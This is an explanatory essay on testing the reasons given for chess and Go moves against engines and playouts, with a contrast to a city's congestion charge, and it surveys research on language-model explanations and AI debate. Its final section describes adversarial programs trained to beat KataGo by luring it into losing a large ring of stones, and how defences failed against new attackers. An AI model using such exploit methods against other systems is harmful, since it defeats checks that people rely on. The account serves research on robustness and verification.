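# Checking the reasons given for a plan: playouts in chess and Go, and what can replace them in the real world

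## What makes a claim about a chess or Go move easy to check, and what does a real plan lack?

A plan usually comes with reasons. A chess player who gives up a pawn may explain that the sacrifice opens a line towards the enemy king. A council that wants to charge drivers for entering the city centre may explain that the charge will shorten journeys. This explanation, the stated reason, is distinct from both the plan and the process that produced it. Language models now supply plans and stated reasons together, usually in fluent prose. In chess and Go, a program can help to test a stated reason within seconds. A council has no such program, and finding a replacement requires first understanding what the program does.

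### Engines

In chess and Go, two players take turns, both see the whole board, and the rules involve no chance. An engine is a program that searches possible continuations of a game and scores the resulting positions. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are well-known chess engines, and KataGo is a leading Go engine.

The search assumes good play from both sides. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine tries each of its own moves, then each reply, and gives every resulting position a number called the evaluation, which is high if White stands better and low if Black does. It then works backwards, choosing the move with the highest number when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's, so a move's value depends on the opponent's best reply. This procedure is called minimax. The engine keeps repeating the search, one half-move deeper each round, until time runs out. It prints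 the best move, its evaluation, and the main line, which is the sequence of moves it expects if both sides play their best.

No chess engine can search every line. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) puts the number of possible moves in a typical chess position at about 35, which makes more than two trillion lines of eight half-moves. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, but it would still need over an hour to search them all. Engines therefore drop most branches early and follow a few very far. One version of Stockfish, searching to a depth of 50 half-moves, looked at an average of only about 1.5 moves per half-move. A neural network now scores the position at the end of each line. Stockfish's developers train theirs on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero.

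### Playouts

Early Go programmers could not write a good way to evaluate a position. A chess program can make a rough evaluation by adding up the values of the pieces, since a queen is worth more than a pawn. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* explains that a single Go stone is worth little by itself, and that what matters is which groups of stones will survive. There can also be more than 250 possible moves at a turn. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) proposed playing the game to the end with largely random moves and then counting the score, which is easy and exact for a finished game. The program does this many times and picks the move with the best average result. According to *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, this was the first Go program to work from random games, though Abramson had proposed in 1990 to value a position by the expected result of random play. With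 no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, Brügmann's program reached about 25 kyu, a beginner's level, on a small board.

In computer Go, "playout" originally meant one of these random games. IEEE Spectrum gives an example in which random continuations win 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, so the program prefers A. These percentages can mislead because they measure how a move fares against random replies. If one reply out of 200 refutes the move, random play finds it only about once in 200 games, so the average hardly changes, but a strong opponent finds it every time. Later programs reduced this weakness by growing a search tree towards the promising moves. Since AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs from the AI company DeepMind, neural networks have replaced random games for evaluation, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

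"Playout" can now also mean continuing a game from any given position to see what follows, usually with a program choosing the moves for both sides. A playout is useful for checking a reason when both sides play well.

### What an advantage of +100 means

Chess engines state an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 is nominally one pawn ahead. The link with actual pawns has grown loose, and most people find a winning chance easier to read. Lichess, a chess website, converts one into the other with a formula that it benchmarks on games among players rated 2300, who are strong amateurs:

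winning chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

For +100 the exponent is −0.368, exp(−0.368) is about 0.692, and 1/1.692 is about 0.59. A one-pawn advantage therefore gives a player about a 59% chance, compared with 50% in a level position. The curve flattens at both ends, so a mistake that loses 300 centipawns lowers a player's chance from 50% to 25% in a level game, but only from about 99% to about 96% at +1200.

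The percentage depends on who is playing and how draws are counted. On Stockfish's own scale, +100 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, with draws counted separately, and at zero nearly every such game ends in a draw. The Lichess curve doesn't count draws separately, so +100 can be 59% there and 50% on Stockfish's scale. On either scale, the advantages people want explained can be small. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested explanations on positions where the best move was worth 75 to 125 centipawns, or roughly 57% to 61% on the Lichess curve.

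### Three things a checker may want to know

Someone who hears "this move is good because it restricts the enemy king" may want to know whether the move is good, whether it does restrict the king, or whether that is why the player or program chose it, and the answers can differ.

An engine evaluates whether a move is good but may not give a reason. The former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand, whom Cui and colleagues quote, said that people can still disagree with engines but can no longer explain why.

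You can partly check whether a reason is true of a position by looking at the board, for example to see whether there is a pawn on d6. But a reason also has to bear on the result, and a true one may not. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" holds in the sampled positions that follow the best move and fails in those that follow a weaker one. It still explains very little, because the pawn is also on d6 in similar positions where a later mistake has lost the advantage. Cui and colleagues point out that a description can also sound plausible but leave out the detail on which the whole line depends.

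Playing on from a position cannot show whether the stated reason is why the player, human or engine, chose the move. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not how well it agrees with the engine's internal reasoning. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that researchers cannot expect decision makers to explain accurately why they decided as they did. They describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not describe how they did it. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with the nurses, and some of those cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Conversely, someone may fluently give a full explanation that played no part in their choice.

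### Conditions that make a check cheap

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses Go to show how a weak judge can check a strong player. When AlphaZero proposes a move, a much weaker player can't tell from the board whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play against the first from that move to the end of the game, and a novice can then count the score to see who won. The full reason for the move is the whole tree of possible games, which is far too large to show to anyone. One game between strong players is evidence about that tree, but not proof.

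Several conditions have to hold together for this to work so cheaply:

- Exact rules fix which moves are legal and what position follows from each.
- Everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as winning.
- Anyone can set the position up again and try the other move.
- The answer comes in seconds, so a checker can ask thousands of times.
- The list of possible replies is limited and complete.
- There is a judge that plays better than whoever gave the reason.

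*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Wei, lists similar properties of the tasks on which AI systems are easiest to train. These include agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, and check results that closely match the solution's real quality.

The strong judge is the condition people are most likely to take for granted. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves in 1970, but that this would have stopped working by the late 1990s because the moves grandmasters chose were not always the ones that won. Chess programs can still be ranked by their results against one another, which don't depend on human judgment of the moves.

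This kind of competition produces engines that players treat as oracles, sources reliable enough to settle whether a claim is true. Cui and colleagues grant that engines are "not formally optimal" but still use their verdicts as ground truth, the correct answers against which they score claims. This is a working convention, since even these engines can be beaten. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that KataGo had a 90.8% success rate in matches against an exact solver on endgame puzzles. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 18, the previous oracle.

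### The same conditions for a city's charge

A council might propose charging drivers to enter the city centre on weekdays, as Stockholm first did in a 2006 trial. The reason it gives is that enough drivers will switch to buses and trains to make everyone's journeys shorter.

The council can set exact rules for the charge's boundary, hours and price, but no rules determine what the city will look like a month later. In chess the next position follows from the move, whereas what happens in the city depends on many people's decisions, the weather and the price of fuel. Even the starting position can be disputed. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that nobody can definitively describe a policy problem, and it is unclear whether this one concerns queues, exhaust fumes or money for the buses.

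Agreeing on the result is even harder. Traffic may fall while some shops lose trade, and a cleaner pays the same charge as a banker. Two residents can accept every figure in the council's report and still disagree about whether the charge worked. Rittel and Webber held that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. The council can secure some agreement by naming a measure in advance, such as the number of cars that cross the boundary between seven and nine in the morning. This gives the claim about traffic a definite answer, but doesn't settle whether the plan is good.

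A chess player can go back to the same position and try another move, but the council also cannot run the same spring twice, once with the charge and once without it. It can compare this year with last year, or its own streets with those of another city, but something else will differ, perhaps a new tram line or a downturn that kept people at home. Withdrawing the charge would not restore the old position either, since some people will have sold their cars. Journeys may well get shorter, but the council will still not know for certain that the charge was the cause, so the stated reason for the plan is harder to check than its result.

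The effects of a real plan also take time to appear. Drivers may change their route within a week, but it takes years to change where people choose to live and where firms open. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to verify. Irving and colleagues observe that two parties cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The council and its critics have the same problem until the charge begins, because they cannot yet observe its effects.

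Nobody can list every possible reply to the council's plan. Drivers can leave home earlier, park just outside the boundary, share cars, dispute their fines or vote the council out, and the most important reply may be one that nobody listed. Minimax, which assumes the opponent's best reply, is also less useful here. That assumption is safe in a game because a player who keeps playing well will do at least as well against any other reply. Residents are not trying to beat the council, so their most damaging response is a poor guide to what they are likely to do.

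A real plan also lacks a judge of proven skill. Transport economists know more about the subject than most councillors do, but planners have no record of thousands of games won and lost against one another, so it is hard to show that a reviewer judges better than the planner whose reasons are under review. In Manheim's medical example, if a system prescribed better treatments than doctors do, its departures from normal practice would look like mistakes, and doctors would reject them. Reviewers could likewise reject a good charge, or approve a bad one that came with a persuasive case.

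Games and real plans differ in degree. Some real tasks are easy to check. A programmer with a good set of tests can find out in seconds whether code works in the cases the tests cover, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Wei adds that people can sometimes make checking easy by doing the slow work beforehand, as when someone writes the tests once and then runs them on any number of programs. Parts of the charge are also easy to check. Testing whether the cameras can read number plates in the rain takes one wet afternoon. Checks in the games are also less conclusive than their speed suggests. Nobody has established what result follows from perfect play by both sides in chess, and a playout between two engines, however strong, follows a single path through the tree of possible moves.

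## How is the reason given for a move tested against an engine?

The simplest test is to change the one feature that a reason cites, keep the rest of the position fixed, and check whether the result changes. This is called a counterfactual test, and it needs no engine. For example, in an endgame with six pieces, White has a king on g1 and a rook on a1, and Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. (Letters name the columns, and numbers name the rows, counted from White's side.) White moves the rook to a8 and gives checkmate, because the rook controls the whole back row and Black's own pawns fill the three squares in front of the king.

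One possible explanation is that the move works because the pawns block the king's escape. To test this, we can move the h-pawn to h6 and play the same move. The king can now escape to h7, so the reason passes the test. Moving either of the other pawns up one square also lets the king out. Another possible explanation is that the move works because White holds the a-file. But if the rook starts on b1 instead, it still mates by going to b8, so this reason fails even though White does hold the a-file. The rook needs a clear path to the back row, and with a white pawn on a2 there is no mate.

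A counterfactual test can mislead when a feature has a backup. If a white bishop is added on d3, moving the h-pawn to h6 no longer saves Black, because the bishop guards h7 and the king still can't go there. The test suggests that the pawn on h7 doesn't matter, although it blocks the king's escape square. To see that the pawn matters, a checker has to move it and remove the bishop in the same test.

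Mate is also an unusually clear result. Most reasons concern a small advantage that appears several moves later, and then only an engine can show whether the result has changed. Changing just one thing is hard in a crowded position, because a single pawn move opens lines for some pieces and leaves squares unguarded. Researchers have therefore built other engine-based tests, which measure different things.

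### Checking single claims

A chess commentary usually makes several claims, some of which are plain facts about the board. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to mark commentaries out of five with the help of an engine's evaluation. To improve the commentaries, they also identified the chess concepts, such as king safety, that a move affected most inside Leela Chess Zero's neural network, and passed these to the model that wrote the text. Five experienced players rated the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness rose from 0.36 for the language model alone to 0.60, about the same as for comments that people had posted on a chess forum.

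The automatic marker was less reliable than the players. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) includes a fluent commentary that the marker scored 4.9 out of 5, although two of the commentary's three main claims were false. Of the 1,948 commentaries it marked in a larger test, 451 were wrong in at least half of their checkable statements, yet a third of those 451 still received a high mark for relevance. The marker's scores distinguished fluent models from clumsy ones, but did not distinguish a model's correct commentaries from its incorrect ones.

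Hebbar and colleagues replaced the overall mark with a check of each claim. A language model splits the commentary into small statements and chooses a tool to check each one, such as Stockfish or a program that lists the squares a piece attacks. One of their examples is the claim that a queen move to e4 "centralizes the queen", attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. The queen does reach the centre, but the list of squares it attacks from e4 doesn't include b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. Because two of the three statements are false, the whole claim counts as false.

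By this measure, 22.0% of the statements that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made without tools were wrong, compared with 9.2% when it could consult the tools while writing. Even the best system covered only 58.3% of the points that expert annotators had made about the same moves, so a commentary could be accurate but incomplete. Four experienced players agreed with 83% to 94% of the check's rejections, but with only 14% to 57% of its acceptances, on a small sample. The error rates exclude purely strategic claims because no tool can settle them.

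"White holds the a-file" would also pass this kind of check, because it is true. Testing whether a true reason affects the result requires comparing positions.

### Comparing good positions with bad ones

Press and Golubev test whether the idea behind a reason still separates good positions from bad ones in positions that the explainer has not seen. Their test works as follows:

1. Take a position from a master game and choose two moves: the best one, which keeps a modest advantage, and a weaker one, which loses it. The explainer has to say what becomes true after the best move but not after the other.
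2. Let Stockfish play both sides for at least six half-moves after each move, until neither king is in check and no obvious capture is pending. Then branch into several plausible continuations. Twelve of the resulting positions follow the best move and keep the advantage (the positives), and twelve follow the weaker move (the negatives).
3. Make eight "nearby negatives". These follow the best move and share most of their moves with a positive, but near the end the favoured player chooses a weaker move and the advantage goes.
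4. Show the explainer four positives and four negatives, but none of the nearby negatives. Write its idea, which Press and Golubev call a motif, as a short Python program that looks at a board and returns True or False.
5. Run the program on eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives that the explainer has not seen. Work out the share of correct answers in each group, and take the lowest of the three as the score.

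Taking the lowest share makes the test strict. A motif that is right on seven of the eight positives, all eight negatives and two of the eight nearby negatives has an average accuracy of 71% but scores 25%. A program that always returns True scores zero. The motif about a black pawn on d6 also scores zero if it returns True on every nearby negative.

The nearby negatives serve roughly the same purpose as the pawn on h6 in the endgame. In a counterfactual test, however, the checker changes the feature that the reason cites, whereas here Stockfish changes a move, which may change several features at once. A high score therefore shows that a motif is correlated with the advantage, but not that it causes it. The back-rank mate would not qualify as a test position, because Press and Golubev exclude forced mates on the grounds that the mating line already explains the move.

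The test used 100 positions. Eight language models that were simply asked for motifs had average scores between 3.1% and 17.3%, and Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored lowest. Many of the motifs described incidental features of the boards the models were shown. One from Fable 5 required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5, and one from Opus 5, another Anthropic model, required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Both fitted the examples but also held in every nearby negative, so both scored zero.

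Press and Golubev then had the models build a stock of general motifs before explaining any particular move, using a method they call BinProp. It uses 200,000 positions that Stockfish has already scored, half of them good for the player to move and half bad. A language model proposes a motif as code, and BinProp counts how often it holds in each half. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely repeat one already in the stock. After 100 proposals, it explains a particular move by picking the motifs that have large gaps and fit the eight example boards.

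With BinProp, Fable 5's score rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models in chess. Press and Golubev repeated the test in three other games, with engines made for those games:

| Game | Fable 5, asked directly | Fable 5 with BinProp | Models that improved | Best score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.1% | 29.6% | 8 of 8 | 29.6% (Fable 5) |
| Go | 15.9% | 31.4% | 8 of 8 | 31.4% (Fable 5) |
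| Draughts | 35.5% | 24.1% | 7 of 8 | 52.8% (Kimi-K3) |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 26.9% | 32.7% | 8 of 8 | 33.6% (GLM-5.2) |

Draughts was the only game in which Fable 5 did worse with BinProp than without it. In chess, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 8.8 percentage points. The comparison is also uneven, because the models that answered directly had eight boards to learn from, while BinProp had those eight and 200,000 more with the engine's scores attached.

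The scores are useful for comparing ways of finding motifs, but they are a poor measure of how good an explanation is in absolute terms. A score of 29.6%, for example, doesn't mean that three explanations in ten are right. Tossing a coin for each of the 24 positions would give an average score of about 35%, which is higher than any of the eight models scored in chess. Coin tosses spread their errors evenly over the three groups. A real feature of the board tends to be shared by all the positions that grew out of one game, so a wrong motif is often wrong about a whole group, and its score is then zero.

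Some evidence links higher scores to better chess. Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs and used each set to build a simple program for evaluating positions. Programs built from higher-scoring motifs agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. The correlation between score and agreement was 0.66.

The evidence from people is weaker. Fifteen titled players, nine of them FIDE Masters (the international federation's title below International Master), compared pairs of explanations from the same model without knowing which came from BinProp. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. That range includes 50%, so the players may have had no real preference. On questions where everyone agreed, the figure was 74.6%, but this is based on 71 choices, with an interval from 48.4% to 94.7%. When two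 players judged the same question, they chose the same explanation only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If strong players disagree this much, a larger study may narrow the interval without producing a clear winner.

It is also unclear which part of BinProp accounts for its scores. In shorter runs, three of the four best models scored higher when they proposed each motif without feedback on earlier ones. Choosing at random among the motifs that fitted the example boards worked about as well as BinProp's ranking. Removing the check that a motif fits those boards lowered scores far more. Without that check, and with motifs ranked by their gap alone, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%.

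Finally, the test scores the code, not the explanation that people read. A program later turns the chosen motif into sentences, and a language model rewrites them to read more smoothly. Another program checks the facts it can, such as where the pieces stand and how many there are.

### Playing from a description

Cui and colleagues count a description of a strategy as good if a player who reads it then plays better. They use chess puzzles, in which the solver has to find a strong sequence of moves for one side. For each puzzle, Stockfish supplies its best move at each of the solver's turns and the three strongest replies at each of the opponent's turns. A language model turns this tree of moves into a paragraph, and a player then tries to solve the puzzle with its help.

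A player who follows the description may do well against the best reply but lose to another. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with noughts and crosses. Suppose a player follows a fixed list of rules: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. If the opponent opens in the centre, these rules earn a draw. If the opponent opens in a corner, the player takes the centre and the opponent takes the opposite corner. With nothing to win or block, the player takes a third corner. The opponent has to block by taking the fourth, and now threatens to complete two lines, of which the player can stop only one.

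Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing looks for such failures in chess. The player makes a move, and Stockfish picks the opponent's three best replies. The player answers each of the three, and Stockfish scores the position after each answer. The puzzle continues only from the reply that the player handled worst. When the puzzle ends, the Lichess formula converts the evaluation of the final position into a number between 0 and 1. Looking for the worst outcome among all possible replies would take far too many moves from the player. Trying three replies at each turn and continuing from only one makes the work grow in proportion to the length of the puzzle. However, a reply outside the three may do more damage, so the true worst case can be lower than the score.

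The player in the main experiment was o3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. Over 100 puzzles, o3 scored 0.622 with no help, and Stockfish scored 0.877. o3 scored 0.648 when given a description it had written from a list of concepts, such as "fork", and 0.813 when given one it had written from the engine's strategy. The strategy description closed about three quarters of the gap to the engine, and the concept description closed about a tenth. Scores varied by around 0.04 between runs, so the improvement from concepts may be noise.

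A player can learn from concepts what kind of idea to look for, but not which move to play. In one puzzle, the only legal capture was for Black's king to take a rook, but the descriptions written from concepts alone recommended captures with the queen. When Cui and colleagues gave o3 the engine's tree of moves without turning it into prose, the model scored 0.851, so putting the strategy into words lost some useful information.

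The score also depends on which model reads the text, so it doesn't measure the text alone. Concept descriptions that had barely helped o3 raised the score of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, from 0.195 to 0.475. Part of the reason is that o3 had added moves of its own when it wrote the descriptions.

Cui and colleagues recruited 30 students to find out whether a language model can stand in for human readers. The students were given 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics, and the book's printed solutions served as the human-written descriptions. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. The best possible score was 0.722.

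| Description | Students, main line only | Students, three replies | o3, main line only | o3, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| Written by a person | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |

The students do better with the text by o3 when the opponent sticks to the main line, but better with the text from the book when the test includes three replies. The differences are small, at 0.031 and 0.018 respectively, while scores typically varied by 0.12 to 0.13. The reversal is a reason to test more than one reply, but it is weak evidence that people write better descriptions. When o3 was the reader, it did better with its own text in both tests, so a test with o3 in place of the students would not have shown the reversal. The scores with three replies may also be too high for all readers, because the researchers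 stopped following a line once the player had departed from the engine's best move.

A description can help a player find the right move and still give a false reason for it. In one of the book's puzzles, White's queen takes a black knight on d5. The book explains that if Black's queen recaptures, a white knight gives check on c7 and wins the queen back. The text by o3 recommends the same capture and the same knight check, but describes the first move as "grabbing the d-pawn". A reader who follows it would play the right moves but wrongly think that White had taken a pawn instead of a knight.

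The two tests of explanations can also give conflicting results for the same text. Press and Golubev had Fable 5 write plans by this method, turned the plans into code and ran them through their own test. The plans scored 2.4%, slightly below the 3.1% for asking the model directly. A plan that lists what to do against each reply can be very useful to the player making the moves without naming any feature that quiet positions ten moves later have in common.

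### Playing strength as a proxy

Measuring how well the explainer plays takes less work. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, a small language model connected to Leela Chess Zero's neural network. For any position, it recommends a move, gives the line it expects to follow, and writes a few paragraphs of explanation. They treat its playing strength as "a proxy for the accuracy" of its recommendations, arguing that an explanation is no use if it recommends a blunder.

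By this measure QUEEN does very well. From 32 games against engines of known strength, Bhaskar and colleagues estimate its rating at 2697, close to the median grandmaster's rating of 2730 in fast games on Lichess. Over the same number of games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimated rating of 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 2071. A difference of about 600 points means the stronger player should score 97% against the weaker one.

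Playing strength measures only the move. Stockfish would score higher than QUEEN, although it gives no explanations. QUEEN's lead over Gemini and Sol shrinks when the test covers more of the answer. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, 68.8% of the lines QUEEN predicted contained no serious mistake, compared with 66.9% for Gemini and 65.1% for Sol. QUEEN's explanations got lower grades than theirs. A language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess ideas correctly, and gave QUEEN 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and Sol 3.61. GPT-5.6 Luna got 2.94, although it plays nearly 900 rating points below QUEEN. Even a 3 on this scale allows for serious false claims about patterns on the board.

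The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the highest mark to its own work, and no human players checked the grades. Still, some errors are easy to see. One sample explanation from QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

The training method may explain how a program can play so well and describe the board so badly. In each round, QUEEN's current version proposes three moves and explains the position after each. A second language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position. The program discards the merged explanation if Stockfish rates its line of moves as worse than the line QUEEN first predicted. The next version learns from the remaining explanations. Seven rounds raised the estimated rating from 1782 to 2697. The process checks only the moves, so a false remark about pins, outposts or development can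 go into the next version's training if it comes with good moves. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

To test whether QUEEN simply copies the move that Leela's network prefers and adds a reason afterwards, researchers compared the two systems' choices in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN chose a different move in 53.8% of them. This makes plain copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still choose a move before finding a reason for it.

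### What the tests use up

Most of these tests rely heavily on an engine and on replayed positions, and some also need the same player, or many similar players, to try repeatedly.

| Test | What the engine does | Positions and replays | Players and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Nothing if the result is mate, otherwise scores both versions | One position with one piece moved | None |
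| Claim checking (Hebbar and colleagues) | Helps to check the claims that tools can settle | 325 pairs of a position and a move | Expert notes on 125 pairs, and four players to check the verdicts |
| Motif test (Press and Golubev) | Plays and scores every continuation | 32 positions from each of 100 starting points, and 200,000 more for BinProp | 15 titled players |
| Playing from a description (Cui and colleagues) | Supplies the strategy, picks the replies and scores the results | 100 puzzles, with up to three replies at each turn, in five runs | A language model as the player, and 30 students on 30 other puzzles |
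| Playing strength (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Supplies opponents and checks predicted lines | 32 full games and 2,000 separate positions | Eight engine opponents |

The council with the plan to charge drivers could most easily borrow claim checking. If its report gives the number of cars that enter the centre each morning, someone can check that number against the recorded count. But Hebbar and colleagues say their method needs a source of definite answers for some claims and expert notes for the rest, and they have tried it only in chess. The council has no such source for its main claim, that drivers will switch to buses and trains.

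No council has what the other tests would require. The motif test would need positives, which are versions of the city where the charge had shortened journeys, and negatives, where the council had chosen a weaker plan. A nearby negative would be the same city with the same charge, up to the month when someone cut the bus service and the benefit disappeared. The council would need 32 of these for a single decision. To test its written plan as Cui and colleagues test theirs, it would have to give the plan to a transport department, observe how the department handled three different responses from drivers, and return the city to its starting point each time.

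## What does an engine's verdict leave unsettled?

A chess player has the exact rules, replays and strong judge that the council lacks, but can still end up with a bad reason.

### Reasons that fit the wrong move

A good explanation of a move should at least help a reader identify the move. If a teacher says that White must bring the king closer and stop a pawn from becoming a queen, a pupil looking at the board should have a fair chance of guessing what White plays. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, turned this idea into a test called move recoverability. A language model reads a position, names a move and explains it. A program then masks the explanation by deleting the move and similar notation. Another model, the decoder, has to guess the move from the position and the masked text.

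The main test used 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote the explanations in three styles (brief, calculating and teaching) and also served as the decoder. Depending on the style, the decoder recovered the model's move in 38% to 40% of cases and the puzzle's solution in 6% to 9%. In one example, the decoder correctly inferred from the masked text that the model had moved a piece from e5 to e6, but the solution was a move from d5 to e4.

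The low figure for the solution is less surprising given that GPT-4.1-mini found the solution in only 7% to 9.5% of the puzzles, and we shouldn't expect an explanation of a wrong move to point to the right one. About half of the model's moves were illegal. But the two figures together show that at least three quarters of the moves the decoder recovered were wrong. The explanations fitted those moves well enough to identify them, so a reader without the solution would have seen only a move and a reason that agreed.

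The 38% to 40% may also overstate how much the text conveys. A model that sees the same board twice may simply choose the same move twice. With other decoders, recovery fell to between 7% and 8% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 6% and 10% for Qwen3-32B. On 50 of the puzzles, Parfenova also varied what these two decoders saw:

| What the decoder saw | Llama recovered the model's move | Qwen recovered the model's move |
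|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Adding the masked explanation to the position helps the decoders so little that the difference could be due to chance. They do well only when the text still reveals the move. Both decoders are weak chess players and often returned no readable move, so a stronger decoder might get more out of the same text. The masking also left clues, such as talk of promoting a pawn, in 57% of a sample of 60 explanations. A harsher mask removed these clues, but it may have removed some of the real reasoning too.

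An explanation can also influence a reader without informing them. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, ranked all the legal moves in the same 50 puzzles. In the brief style, it put the solution among its top three moves in 42% of puzzles when given only the position, but in 26% when also given an explanation written for a different puzzle. The puzzle's own explanation, once masked, did not reliably improve the result.

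None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, and newer ones choose much better moves. But the newer models' reasons may not be much better. Fable 5 scored only 3.1% when its motifs had to hold in positions it hadn't seen.

### Exact answers and estimates

For some chess positions, there is a verdict without any error. An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program builds one by working backwards:

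1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player who has to move.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

The endgame in which the rook mates on a8 has six pieces, or seven with the extra bishop, so a tablebase covers it either way. The tablebase lists the position as won for White, whereas an engine's +100 is only an estimate of the position where its search stopped. A game starts with 32 pieces, and most of the positions people want explained have far too many pieces for any tablebase.

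An engine's estimates can change when it searches further. KataGo's developer publishes opening books for Go on a small nine-by-nine board, with the engine's verdict on each line of play. According to KataGo's page for these books, the February 2026 update made them about 70% larger and fixed "various blind spots and missed lines". Some lines changed from drawn to won or lost, and others changed the opposite way. Most of the openings listed as drawn in the earlier edition stayed drawn (forum post, *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update*, 2026). But someone who had used the old book to reject a reason for an unusual move might find that the new book supports that reason.

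### Beating a superhuman Go program

Some errors remain even after a very deep search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, used that copy's neural network to predict its replies, and learned from the results. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

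The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger just one move before it loses the ring. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

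Manheim observes that when a chess program recommends a move that a top grandmaster thinks is wrong, people don't conclude that the program is wrong. That is usually sensible, but in these Go games, an amateur who defended the ring because it was in danger would have been right about the danger, and checking that reason against KataGo's evaluation would have led to its rejection.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The new versions defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against these versions and against two defences of their own. For the first defence, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn over nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision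 transformer, in case the network's design was the cause of the weakness.

| Defended program | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
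| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | The same separately trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo won only 27% once KataGo searched 65,536 steps. Training against one known attack also took little compute. But none of the defended programs withstood every new attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which human players find easy to handle. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the cause is something other than the network's architecture, perhaps the way these programs learn by playing against themselves.

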